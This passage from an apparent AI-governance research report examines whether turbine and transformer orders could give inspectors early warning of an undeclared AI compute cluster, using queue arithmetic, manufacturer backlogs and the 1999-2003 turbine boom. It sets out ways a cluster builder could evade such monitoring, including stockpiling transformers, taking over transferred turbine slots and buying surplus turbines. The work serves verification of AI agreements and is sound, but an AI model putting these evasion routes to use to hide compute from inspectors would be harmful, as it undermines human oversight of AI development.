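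In March 2026 the Turkish manufacturer Astor Enerji said four US companies had signed contracts for $769 million of power transformers, to be shipped between 2026 and 2028. That averages $192 million per buyer, enough for several sites or for a sizeable stock. An outsider could not tell from the Reuters account whether the transformers were meant for specific sites or for stock.

Data-center developers can also use a shared purchasing service such as Anza, a US procurement platform that offers buyers supply agreements it has already negotiated (pv magazine, *Easing the transformer procurement bottleneck*, 2026). Anza says this cuts two to six months from the procurement cycle, though it has an interest in making that claim. It does not pool purchases, and each developer deals directly with the manufacturer, so the developer's name should still be on the order. The service does reduce the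 time in which a supplier might mention a new buyer's inquiries to someone else.

A large cloud company could pool purchases without a partner by ordering transformers for its whole building programme and assigning them to sites later. To outsiders, such an order would look much like a utility's routine order for its network.

### Are procurement habits to blame?

The claim that there is no real shortage comes mainly from Patrick Tarver, who owns the brokerage Bolt Electrical and is the only broker Power Magazine names. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the first engineering drawings. In his view, utilities wait longer because their qualification rules and approved-vendor lists exclude unfamiliar suppliers.

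Transformer factories are used unevenly. Fayyaz estimates that factories for large power transformers run at about 70% of capacity worldwide. Lead times average around 12 months in Asia-Pacific and reach 60 months in parts of North America and Europe. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports that buyers are turning to countries with surplus capacity, including Turkey and India. Buying habits also matter. T&D World writes that utilities had not realised they needed to order ahead, and Wood Mackenzie found that buyers who met their manufacturers regularly coped better with the shortage.

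But idle capacity abroad may not be available to an American utility. Fayyaz notes that demand in China and India limits what Asian factories can sell elsewhere. Some manufacturers told GAO they had the capacity to build more transformers but lacked the materials or components. One utility that tried newer foreign suppliers found their quality less consistent. Power Magazine adds that testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content rules legitimately restrict which suppliers a utility can buy from.

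Prices are also evidence against Tarver's view. Thomas and colleagues estimate a 30% supply deficit for power transformers, and unit costs have risen by 77% since 2019. Wood Mackenzie found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020. Manufacturers would have found it hard to raise margins that far if most buyers could get a suitable unit faster and for less from someone else. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) describes finished transmission lines and substations waiting for equipment, and their owners had a strong incentive to look beyond their usual suppliers.

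The transformer shortage is probably real for the market as a whole but avoidable for some buyers. The builder of a hidden cluster is probably one of them, because it needs only a few transformers and can ignore a utility's vendor list. With a lead time of 12 to 14 months, and the earlier assumptions about construction, installation and delay, someone tracking orders would detect the cluster 39 to 48 weeks later than someone using satellite imagery. The time needed to approve drawings would narrow that gap somewhat.

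### A stock of six transformers

Suppose a company owns six identical transformers and builds one cluster a year, using two transformers for each. It can build for three years without ordering more. To continue after that, it can order two replacements each time it takes two out of storage. The table assumes a lead time of 128 weeks, about two and a half years.

| Start of year | In stock | Used | Replacements ordered | Replacements arrive |
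|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Middle of year 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Middle of year 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Middle of year 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Middle of year 6 |

The company never has to wait for transformers, and it orders replacements only after the related construction has begun. If construction takes 104 weeks, the crew takes the transformers out of storage in week 88 and spends 16 weeks installing them. An observer who learns of the replacement order 12 weeks later has four weeks of warning, 100 weeks less than satellite imagery would have given. In the warning formula, the stock reduces the lead time to zero. The observer might also mistake the replacements for a new project and expect a cluster two and a half years later.

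Six units are enough only if replacements arrive within three years. If the lead time rose to four years, the first two replacements would arrive at the start of year 5, so the company would need eight units to keep building through year 4. Longer lead times therefore require a larger stockpile, which is harder to buy without being noticed.

A company that stockpiles transformers still buys them through the normal queue, so an observer can see the purchase. If the company orders six transformers at once, the first pair could power a cluster from week 144, the second from week 196 and the third from week 248. An observer who learns of the order in week 12 has 132, 184 and 236 weeks of warning for the three clusters. Separate orders would give less warning for the second and third. At 100 megavolt-amperes each, the six transformers could supply at most about 600 megawatts.

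The order does not show where the transformers will go or when. The company might install all six at one site as soon as they arrive, keep them for ten years or sell them. An inspector with access to the storage yard could count them every few months and ask about any that were missing. Hauliers could also report when transformers are moved, because large ones need special vehicles. In April 2023 the United States had only ten of the railcars that carry the largest units for the electrical industry. But a haulier's report, like a customs record for an ordinary order, would give only about 16 weeks of warning.

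## How fast the present queues could shorten

A builder doesn't need a stockpile if factories can deliver quickly, and manufacturers of turbines and transformers are now expanding. How long orders go on giving early warning depends on how fast the queues shorten. The wait for a new order is roughly the work ahead of it divided by what the factories produce in a year:

**Wait = backlog ÷ yearly output**

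**Backlog a year from now = backlog today + new orders − output**

The backlog shrinks only when factories ship more than customers order, so a manufacturer can expand for years while its customers wait longer and longer.

### GE Vernova's gas turbines

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract, including firm orders and slot reservations. In its July results, GE Vernova (2026) said it was on track to produce turbines at an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter and 24 gigawatts in 2028, and was taking steps to reach 30 gigawatts in 2030. Dividing 116 by these rates gives waits of 5.8, 4.8 and 3.9 years.

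A buyer who joined the queue that summer would face a wait somewhere in between, because output should rise. If the company makes 22 gigawatts in 2027 and 27 in 2029, halfway between its targets, it will work through the 116 gigawatts early in 2031, after about 4.6 years. The company was quoting similar dates. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that it was taking reservations for 2031, and *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Scott Strazik, as saying it was "more than halfway" to being contracted for that year. If so, a few earlier slots were probably still open, because full order books to the end of 2030 plus half of 2031 would come to about 128 gigawatts, more than the 116 in the backlog.

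GE Vernova has probably met its first target. It had 116 gigawatts under contract at the end of June and 122 at the end of September, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). It signed about 11 gigawatts in those three months, so about 5 left the total, or 20 a year at that rate. Cancelled reservations would also reduce the total, so shipments may have been somewhat lower.

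The next step, to 24 gigawatts, also looks achievable. GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it would get 2 more gigawatts from each of its existing plants at Belfort in France and Greenville in South Carolina. The expansion to 30 gigawatts is less certain. Jaffe cites an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas who thinks the company will go ahead only if future orders firm up. A fall in orders could also stop the expansion, in which case the queue would shorten more slowly than the 2030 target suggests.

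### How many of the reservations will become turbines

GE Vernova's total includes many buyers who have not yet placed a firm order. The figures for September 2025 come from Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025), and the later ones come from MarketBeat's (2026) transcript of an earnings call.

| End of | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
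|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 29 | 33 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Strazik said at an investor conference that customers with a reservation have often paid 20% to 25% of the turbine contract as a deposit, but may not yet have hired a company to build the plant (transcript in GE Vernova, 2026). Although these deposits are large, at least one customer has abandoned deposit money.

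SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbines for American data centers by early 2026. In November it took a $3.7 billion charge after cancelling its remaining reservations with GE Vernova and unwinding some orders (Tom's Hardware, *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*, 2026). It lost about $2.9 billion of the roughly $9.5 billion it had paid in advance (Jolyen, *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*, 2026). Most of the remaining loss came from changes to its contracts.

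Jolyen also reports that SoftBank had reserved nearly 50% more than it needed, and that the head of an energy research company considered overbooking practically necessary for developers who want early delivery. If he is right, the queue includes turbines that nobody plans to install. Reservations made up 56% of GE Vernova's total in March 2026. At that share, they would account for about 73 of the 130 gigawatts that the company expects to have under contract by the end of 2026. If every customer had overbooked by half, a third of those reservations would be surplus, or about 24 gigawatts, which equals a year of output at the 2028 rate. The actual surplus is probably smaller, since few developers can afford to lose billions of dollars on turbines they don't want.

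SoftBank did not leave the queue altogether. Strazik said in December that its contract covers just under 8 gigawatts for one site in Ohio, and that SoftBank had paid more than half the contract's value before receiving any turbines (HeadTopics' *GE VERNOVA*). GE Vernova said that SoftBank's announcements had no effect on it. Analysts at J.P. Morgan thought that if SoftBank's deliveries slipped, GE Vernova could very probably use the slots for other customers (Boursorama's *Le cours de l'action GE Vernova recule*).

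A slot transferred to another buyer is worse for an inspector than a cancelled one. The new holder skips most of the wait, as Microsoft did with Chevron's turbines, while the average wait hardly changes.

### What would shorten the turbine queue

GE Vernova signed 21 gigawatts of new contracts in the first quarter of 2026, 20 in the second and only 11 in the third. The value of its orders still rose 96% in the third quarter from a year earlier. That value could rise despite the slowdown because it covers more than gas turbines, prices have risen, and customers may have been turning old reservations into firm orders. ServerNews reports that gas equipment orders cost over 20% more than in late 2025, an increase manufacturers could hardly charge if they had spare turbines.

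Suppose that GE Vernova ends 2026 with 130 gigawatts under contract, and that new orders then fall to 15 gigawatts a year while it produces 24. Its backlog would shrink by 9 gigawatts a year, to 103 at the end of 2029. The wait would fall by only about a year, from 5.4 years to 4.3.

The company signed contracts for 52 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, a yearly rate of about 69, so 15 a year would be a fall of nearly four-fifths. Demand collapsed after the US gas turbine boom of 1999 to 2003, so an inspector can't rule out such a fall.

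The table gives other possibilities, all starting from 130 gigawatts. The last column shows when the wait would reach 100 weeks. At that lead time, orders and satellite images give equal warning if construction takes 104 weeks. "Rising" output means 22 gigawatts in 2027, 24 in 2028, 27 in 2029 and 30 in each later year.

| New orders a year | Yearly output | Wait at the end of 2029 | Wait falls to 100 weeks |
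|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 GW | 2.4 years | Mid-2030 |
| 15 GW | 24 GW | 4.3 years | 2036 |
| 15 GW, after customers cancel 24 GW of reservations | 24 GW | 3.3 years | 2033 |
| 15 GW | Rising | 3.4 years | End of 2032 |
| 24 GW | 24 GW | 5.4 years | Never |
| 40 GW | Rising | 5.9 years | Not while orders exceed output |

Even if GE Vernova signed no new contracts after 2026, its existing ones would keep the wait for a turbine above 100 weeks until 2030. Only mass cancellations could end the value of turbines as an early warning sooner. If customers gave up all 73 gigawatts of reservations, the firm orders alone would still take about 2.4 years to fill at an output of 24 gigawatts a year.

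A slump limited to AI would shorten the queue less. In April 2026 Strazik told investors that about 80% of the gigawatts under contract were for traditional customers and 20% "explicitly" supported data centers, according to MarketBeat. The 20% share is well below the 50% assumed for illustration in the example of the unnamed buyer, although it too probably leaves out utilities' purchases for data centers. If every contract explicitly for data centers were canceled, the queue would shorten by a fifth.

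GE Vernova expects demand to stay strong. Strazik said in December that the company planned to have at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027, which would nearly sell out its production through 2032. It would have to sign about 42 gigawatts during 2027 to reach that total, and a new customer would then wait about 5.3 years if output rises as the table shows. Strazik has an interest in telling investors that demand will last, but his forecasts for 2026 were too low. In January he expected about 100 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year (Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*), and the company had reached that by March.

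### Why Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi quote different dates

The other two large manufacturers seem to disagree about how long the queue is. In June 2026 Siemens Energy's head of investor relations told S&P Global that the company was "booked out" until its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027 (*Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026). The same month, Javier Cavada, Mitsubishi Power's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told S&P Global that the industry's order books were full through 2030 and that Mitsubishi was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034 (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

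Siemens Energy's date probably covers firm orders only. The company also said its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling very quickly, and reservations became firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average. It had about 60 gigawatts of firm orders in March and expected firm orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of September.

By August Siemens Energy's firm backlog was 69 gigawatts, according to Jaffe, who put the wait at about three years. The company expected to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts in the year, and at that rate the backlog would take 4.3 to 4.6 years to clear. But it had shipped 6 gigawatts in the latest quarter, and at that pace, 24 gigawatts a year, it would clear the firm orders in 2.9 years. The expected 90 to 100 gigawatts would take about four years, so its queue would also last until 2030. If the strong quarter was an exception, the current queue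 is longer than three years.

Mitsubishi's figures are harder to use. Jaffe gives the company's backlog as 35 gigawatts in one place and 32 in another, up from 23 in 2025. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, but its finance chief said this did not mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders.

A delivery date of 2034 doesn't prove that a buyer has to wait eight years. Cavada said that Gulf governments were contracting new plants for after 2030, and a government that wants power in 2033 has no reason to take a turbine in 2029. Siemens Energy, meanwhile, said that buyers were still willing to pay a premium for faster delivery, particularly for data centers. Early slots may therefore go to whoever pays most, which could easily be the builder of a secret cluster. Averages also combine different machines, and a factory can be full for its largest turbines but still have room for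 medium-sized ones.

Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, including a "base market" of 70 to 80 gigawatts that has little to do with AI. This is a manufacturer's forecast and may be optimistic. If it is roughly right, the end of the AI boom would cut demand by about a third, leaving it at more than twice the pre-pandemic average of 30 gigawatts a year that Cavada gives.

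### New transformer factories

Transformer manufacturers don't publish their backlogs in gigawatts, so the wait for a transformer is harder to project, but the opening dates of new factories give some idea of when it could shorten. In September 2026 Hitachi Energy announced a $528 million plant at Gallman, Mississippi, more than twice the size of its existing plant six miles away. Construction was to begin in late 2026 and production in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026), an advocacy article that draws on Hitachi's press release.

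The plant will make transformers of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes for voltages up to 230 kilovolts. One 160-megavolt-ampere unit would be just large enough to supply a 130-megawatt cluster of 100,000 H100s. The plant won't make the 345- and 500-kilovolt transformers that the largest campuses use, so it would do little to shorten the wait for those.

A new factory could shorten waits before it ships anything, because it starts with an empty order book. A customer who signs in early 2028 for one of the first units in 2029 would wait 12 to 24 months. But a factory that starts selling early in a shortage can sell out its first years of production before it opens, as the turbine makers have done.

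Manufacturers need more than buildings and winding machines to raise transformer output. Grain-oriented electrical steel was already scarce, and winding and insulating a large unit takes skilled manual work. Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* calls workforce training and raw materials equally critical. If a manufacturer adds workshops but no bay for high-voltage tests, transformers will queue for testing instead.

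Components have their own queues. The German company Trench makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a high-voltage conductor through a transformer's tank. It has a backlog of nearly $5 billion and yearly revenue of $1.4 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. The backlog equals about 3.6 years of revenue, and some of the orders are for the 2030s. GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to buy Trench for $9 billion. If GE Vernova gives its own factories priority, rival transformer makers could wait longer for bushings.

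One small sign of weaker demand is that orders in GE Vernova's electrification division, which makes transformers and switchgear, fell by 9% in the third quarter of 2026. finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026) describes the fall as probably unimportant. In the first half of the year, the division had received more than $5 billion in data-center orders, over twice its total for all of 2025.

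### The Johns Hopkins forecast

The most detailed forecast of the transformer shortage points to a longer queue. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) models US supply and demand until 2030 for transformers and the power electronics that connect solar farms, batteries, data centers and car chargers. The preprint came out in April 2026 and the journal version that November.

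They first estimated how much equipment the country will need for new power plants, for new loads and to replace worn-out units. They then worked out how much steel, copper and other material each type of equipment contains. A conventional transformer needs about 66 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (1,000 megavolt-amperes), and a data-center transformer needs about 280. They used international trade and production tables to estimate how much of each material US manufacturers could obtain. They defined the shortage as the equipment that could not be built with those materials.

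If electricity demand grows fast, the shortage projected in the preprint reaches about 270 gigavolt-amperes by 2030, or 28.5% of the equipment needed. Copper runs short first, from 2027, followed by steel and nickel. Trade disruption makes the shortage worse. Running existing transformers harder in cool weather (dynamic rating) relieves only part of it.

*US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports a projected shortfall by 2030 of nearly 15% for transformers and up to 30% for other equipment. Data centers account for as much as two-thirds of the shortage. Dvorkin said transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth in demand.

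The queue formula gives a rough estimate of how much a supply shortfall lengthens waits, although the study doesn't forecast lead times. If customers order 100 units in a year and factories deliver 85, the backlog grows by 15 units, or about nine weeks of output. Each year of a 15% shortfall would therefore add about nine weeks to the average wait, as long as customers did not cancel their orders.

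Yao and Dvorkin used materials supply as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because manufacturers keep their capacity data private, and this substitution is the study's main weakness. At 66 tons per gigavolt-ampere, a 160-megavolt-ampere transformer contains about 11 tons of copper. At an assumed $12,000 a ton, that copper costs roughly $130,000, a small part of the transformer's multimillion-dollar price. Transformer makers could therefore outbid many other copper users, so copper may limit them less than the model implies. Shortages of workers, bushings and test bays, which the study does not model directly, could limit them more. The forecast is reasonable evidence that the queue won't clear by itself before 2030, but weak evidence of how long the queue will be.

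The Johns Hopkins figure of a 15% shortfall comes from a different method than the 30% deficit Wood Mackenzie estimated for power transformers in 2025. It also covers distribution transformers, for which Wood Mackenzie put the shortage at only 10% (T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand* (2025)). The lower figure therefore does not mean that the power transformer deficit will halve.

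### Solid-state transformers

A solid-state transformer uses semiconductor switches to convert power to a much higher frequency before it passes through the core. For a given voltage and number of turns, the core's cross-section can shrink in proportion to the increase in frequency. At 6,000 hertz instead of the grid's 60, the cross-section could in principle be a hundred times smaller, though heat and insulation limit the reduction. Solid-state transformers therefore need far less electrical steel, and they can also supply the direct current that chips use.

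These devices are still small. ServerNews reports that one large cloud company has ordered a 6-megawatt outdoor unit from GE Vernova. The order looks like a trial. A 130-megawatt cluster would need about 22 of these units.

Solid-state transformers of this size would also not help a buyer avoid the queue for large power transformers. They suit the last steps between a site's own medium-voltage network and the chips, where distribution transformers are used today. A cluster connected to a 230- or 345-kilovolt line would still need a conventional large power transformer to lower the voltage first. A site with its own medium-voltage generators might not need one, but it can already use ordinary distribution transformers. Solid-state transformers are therefore unlikely to reduce the warning from large transformer orders before 2030.

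### Which orders would stop giving early warning first

The queue for smaller gas turbines is the most likely to be the first that becomes too short to give advance warning, perhaps as early as 2027. Noble's range of 18 to 36 months begins below 100 weeks, so some orders already give no earlier warning than satellite images. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 more medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans another 15, according to Jaffe. Demand may also be weakening, since the Financial Times' *SoftBank’s failed bet on gas turbines for AI drove $3.7bn charge* (2026) reports that SoftBank had ordered too many small turbines as the industry shifted to more efficient models. The loss would matter because several dozen small turbines can power a very large cluster, as xAI showed at Southaven.

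The average wait for power transformers up to 230 kilovolts could be the next to fall below 100 weeks, between 2028 and 2030. It was 128 weeks in mid-2025, so it needs to fall by only about a fifth, and Hitachi Energy's new plant will make this type. But the Johns Hopkins forecast suggests that demand may absorb the extra output, which would keep the average above 100 weeks. Buyers who can use a fast foreign supplier already wait less than that.

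The largest transformers and generator step-up units will probably keep their value as advance warning into the 2030s, since no new plant described here makes them and bushings for the highest voltages are scarce. Large gas turbines should keep theirs longest. It would last until 2030 even if orders stopped, and until at least 2032 in a slump like the one modelled here. These dates assume 104 weeks of construction. For a campus that takes 156 weeks, only large turbines and the slowest custom transformers clearly give any head start now.

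## The gas turbine boom of 1999 to 2003

If demand slumped, how much today's queues shortened would depend on how many buyers cancelled and what happened to their turbines. The last large turbine queue, in the United States between 1999 and 2003, gives some evidence on both. It also shows how well an observer could have predicted new power plants from turbine orders.

### The rush for turbines

Independent power producers, companies that build power plants to sell the electricity, led the boom. Many of their plants were "merchant" plants, which had no long-term customer and sold power at the market price. *Power Reaches High Plateau*, an article in the construction industry magazine ENR, reports that about 83,000 megawatts of new capacity came online between 1999 and 2001, adding nearly 10% to the country's generating capacity.

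Buyers competed for places in the queue for turbines much as they do now. RICHES's *Footnote to History*, a page in a Florida history archive that draws on a 2011 trade article, describes manufacturers rationing factory space, giving priority to preferred American customers and demanding reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits. Annual sales passed 60 gigawatts, compared with a peak of 9 to 10 gigawatts in the mid-1980s. In the last quarter of 2000, PSEG Power ordered 23 gas turbines from GE and Southern Energy ordered 48, according to GE's *Final Results*.

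GE was the largest manufacturer, and its Power Systems division has since become part of GE Vernova. GE's annual reports for 2000 and 2001 show the division's orders rising, and GE's *Form 10-K* (2003) shows them falling. The figures are in dollars and cover the whole division, including steam turbines and services.

| Year | Orders ($bn) | Backlog at year end ($bn) | Equipment part of the backlog ($bn) | Share of equipment due the next year |
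|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | About 14.0 | 16.1 | Not given | Not given |
| 2000 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 21.9 | 63% |
| 2001 | 24.5 | 28.9 | 24.1 | 75% |
| 2002 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 73% |

At the end of 2000, GE planned to deliver 63% of its equipment backlog within a year. At that pace, the whole backlog would have taken about 83 weeks to clear. Some buyers accepted much later delivery dates. In September 2000, PG&E's National Energy Group, an affiliate of the Californian utility, secured 50 turbines for delivery through 2004, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PG&E orders 50 turbines producing 16,000 Mw* (2000). The last could have arrived more than four years after the contract. But few companies could have installed 50 turbines at once, so the schedule probably reflects PG&E's building plans as well as the queue for turbines.

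If a site took 104 weeks to build, an order with an 83-week wait would not have alerted an observer any earlier than satellite images. Only orders for turbines with later delivery dates would have given earlier warning.

### What an observer would have forecast at the peak

In 2001, merchant developers planned to add 380,000 megawatts to a US base of 750,000, according to the energy consultants Sansom and Schaal in *Why it happened?*. That was 14 to 21 years of growth at the industry's previous rate of 2 to 3% a year. ENR found that almost nobody expected developers to build all of it. In the six months after US regulators announced an investigation of the energy trader Enron in October 2001, developers dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity.

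A later estimate suggests that nearly half of the rest was unrealistic. In *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, Platt expected developers to add about 290,000 megawatts of merchant gas plants in the ten years from 1998. If 83,000 of those were running by the end of 2001, about 207,000 were still to come. Counting every plan as a future plant would have given a forecast nearly twice as large. The comparison is rough, because Platt's figure is itself a forecast and the 83,000 megawatts may include other kinds of plant.

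People with much better information were also too optimistic. In *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market*, a forecast from the boom years, Franus saw no sign that orders were weakening. In December 2001, GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts that turbine orders might fall a "little" the next year (Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001)), but the division's orders fell by 42%. By July 2002, GE (2002) forecast a drop of at least 80% in US gas turbine orders and shipments within two years.

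California's grid operator overestimated how much new generation would be built, even though it could check how far construction had progressed. It had projected 6,490 megawatts, but developers cancelled or delayed 2,205 megawatts, equal to about a third of the projection, according to California ISO's *Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2003). The operator blamed developers' finances, restrictive permits and the cost of upgrading transmission lines.

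Platt attributes the national collapse to high gas prices, the California electricity crisis, Enron's failure, a surplus of power plants in regions such as Texas and New England, and the withdrawal of credit. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), the chairman of the federal energy regulator told a Senate committee in July 2002 that projected construction had fallen dramatically as credit downgrades made borrowing more expensive.

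### What happened to Calpine's turbines

Calpine, an independent power producer in San Jose, California, was one of the largest buyers. The trade paper World-Generation reported that it bought 45 gas turbines in 1998 and 18 in 1999, and that in 1999 it planned to own 25,000 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2004. Calpine later raised the target to 70,000 megawatts by 2005.

At the height of the boom, Calpine ordered 21 more turbines from GE and 36 from Siemens Westinghouse, all for delivery in 2003 and 2004. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems counted 199 gas turbines in Calpine's operating plants and projects, totaling more than 50,000 megawatts. Of these, 58 came from deals with two other developers, Panda and SkyGen. Calpine gained 34 GE turbines when it acquired SkyGen, so an observer who had seen only the original order would probably have linked them to the wrong company.

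Calpine had far less under construction than these totals suggest. Calpine's *Form 8-K* (2001) lists 5,837 megawatts in operation that April and 14,520 under construction. In January 2002 the company decided to finish the 27 projects it was building and put another 34 on standby. It then expected to have 26,300 megawatts running by mid-2003, with 15,100 on hold, according to ENR's *Calpine Pulls the Plug on Plants*. The 26,300 megawatts was close to the target Calpine had set before the peak of the boom, and about half of what its turbine count implied.

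In February 2003, Calpine (2003) announced that GE, Siemens Westinghouse and Toshiba had agreed to let it cancel 87 gas turbines and 44 steam turbines. It had already cancelled 11 of those gas turbines. It was keeping another 38 gas turbines for future projects. The table shows what an observer with access to the manufacturers' records could have seen.

| What Calpine did | Gas turbines | Likely entry in the manufacturer's records |
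|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the order | 11 | A cancelled order |
| Kept the right to buy or cancel | 76 | An order with no agreed final price |
| Kept the turbine for a future project | 38 | An ordinary order |
| Put the turbine up for sale in summer 2003 | 2 | The original order, in Calpine's name |

The two turbines for sale may have been among the 38. Calpine did not say how many of the 38 it had in storage and how many the factories still had to deliver. It expected to pay another $445 million by 2005 for the 38 and nine steam turbines, so it was not simply waiting to cancel its orders.

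Altogether, 125 of Calpine's gas turbines had no plant under construction. That was 63% of its turbines if the total was still 199, but the company may have ordered or cancelled others in the meantime. In February it called the agreement the "latest phase" of its turbine restructuring, so there had been earlier changes.

Cancelling the orders was cheap. Calpine estimated that cancelling all 131 turbines would cost a total of $207 million, about 6% of the $3.4 billion in future payments it would avoid. Its lenders approved, and GlobalCapital's *Calpine Avoids Turbine Expenditures* reports that the price of the company's bank debt rose after the announcement.

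### How surplus turbines reached new sites

Calpine (2003) wrote down the two turbines it was selling that summer by $17.2 million, or $8.6 million each. PG&E had paid an average of about $30 million per turbine in 2000, so the loss was probably substantial. Calpine planned to sell the turbines together with construction management services, which suggests that the buyer was about to install them in its own plant. The buyer would not have needed to order new turbines from a factory for that plant.

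Other companies also had turbines they might not need. By mid-2002, less than two years after the company secured its 50 turbines, PG&E National Energy Group's *Form 10-Q* (2002) included a note on writing down the value of turbines and development projects. Modern Power Systems' *GE shows the H turbine to the world* reported that in late 2003 John Rice, the head of GE Power Systems, expected the market to stay depressed until at least the end of 2004. A developer with money therefore had at least two years to look for a surplus turbine.

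An observer who watched only the factories would have overestimated construction during the boom and underestimated it once developers started using surplus turbines, as with the utilities' stockpiled transformers. The sale of a surplus turbine would also give as little warning as taking a transformer out of storage. Fermi America's first Siemens turbines suggest that turbines can be sold this way even when they are scarce.

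### How much of the ordered equipment entered service

The figures from the boom do not track turbines from order to operation. Sansom and Schaal count planned megawatts, GE counts dollars, and ENR's figure of 82,000 megawatts combines other companies' delays and cancellations. A national completion rate based on them would mean very little, but GE's accounts allow a rough estimate for its own customers.

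GE began 2002 with a backlog of $28.9 billion, took $14.2 billion in new orders and had revenue of $22.9 billion. Without cancellations, the backlog should have ended the year at about $20.2 billion, but GE reported $3.5 billion less. The same calculation comes within about $0.5 billion of the reported backlog in 2000 and 2001, so cancellations probably explain most of the gap.

The true value of cancelled orders is probably higher, because GE's revenue included termination fees from customers who had cancelled, which were not payments for delivered equipment. These fees added $0.9 billion to profit after costs. Adding that amount gives an estimate of about $4.4 billion of orders cancelled in 2002, or 18% of the equipment GE had still to deliver at the end of 2001.

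Some customers cancelled later, and others probably took delivery and put the turbines in storage. Immelt's remarks in December 2001 suggest a lower estimate. He said customers had already found sites and financing for 90% of the units due in 2002. Deliveries due that year made up 75% of the equipment backlog, so about 68% of the backlog was due in 2002 and already had sites and financing.

Between two-thirds and four-fifths of GE's equipment backlog at the peak therefore probably entered service. The share was presumably higher for turbines GE delivered earlier in the boom. Firm orders were a much more reliable guide to what would be built than developers' plans, although the completion rate differed greatly between buyers, as Calpine shows.

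### How quickly the wait fell

GE's equipment backlog had fallen to $13.1 billion by the end of 2002. A year earlier, GE had planned to deliver about $18.1 billion of equipment during 2002, and at that pace it could have cleared the backlog in 38 weeks. By this measure, the wait had fallen from 83 weeks at the end of 2000.

GE then slowed production. It announced 2,500 job cuts in July 2002. Its main turbine factory, in Greenville, South Carolina, shipped 33 heavy-duty gas turbines in the first quarter of 2003, down from 69 a year earlier, according to GE (2003). At the delivery rate planned for 2003, the backlog would take about 71 weeks to clear, almost the same as at the end of 2001.

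Estimating the wait by dividing backlog by output can hide a collapse in demand. When a factory slows down because it has too few orders, the estimated wait stays long even though a new customer could get a machine sooner. After a slump, an inspector should ask manufacturers for their earliest open slot and ask developers what equipment they have for sale.

### How far the comparison holds today

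GE Vernova's queue is about five years long, much longer than GE's was during the boom. If customers cancelled 18% of the gigawatts it expects to have under contract by the end of 2026, that would have about the same effect as the cancellations in one of the earlier scenarios. If they cancelled a third, filling the rest at 24 gigawatts a year would still take 3.6 years.

Cancelling does not seem to have been much cheaper for most buyers then. GE's contracts required customers to cover what GE had already invested and at least part of its lost profit. The $0.9 billion in net termination fees was about a fifth of the estimated value of the cancelled orders, a share similar to the deposits GE Vernova's customers often pay on a reservation. Calpine's 6% suggests that a large customer can negotiate better terms once a manufacturer needs its business. SoftBank lost more, about 30% of what it had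 paid in advance, but it cancelled while turbines were still scarce.

The buyers were more vulnerable during the earlier boom. GE's 20 largest customers accounted for 70% of its demand, and by December 2001 they had asked to reschedule deliveries for the next three years. Many of them were independent producers that depended on credit, so the loss of confidence after Enron hit them at the same time. Today, about 80% of GE Vernova's contracted gigawatts are for traditional customers. Microsoft and Meta also have large incomes from other businesses and long power contracts, which merchant plants lacked. Heavily indebted developers such as Fermi America are more like Calpine.

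Manufacturers are also expanding more cautiously. GE Power Systems' revenue more than doubled between 1999 and 2002, though partly because prices rose. GE Vernova plans to increase turbine output by half between 2026 and 2030. Slower expansion makes buyers wait longer now, but would leave fewer factories idle if demand fell.

These differences make a sudden collapse of the whole queue less likely than in 2002. A smaller wave of cancellations among speculative developers could still matter, because the builder of a hidden cluster would need few turbines. PG&E planned for its 50 turbines to support 16,000 megawatts, or 320 megawatts each, probably including steam turbines that run on their exhaust heat. One surplus turbine of that size could power 100,000 H100s.

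## An undeclared cluster of 100,000 chips

The companies in the earlier cases had reasons or duties to disclose their purchases, but the owner of a cluster that breaks an AI agreement would want to disclose nothing. Suppose such an owner plans to run 100,000 H100s and declares neither the site nor the equipment.

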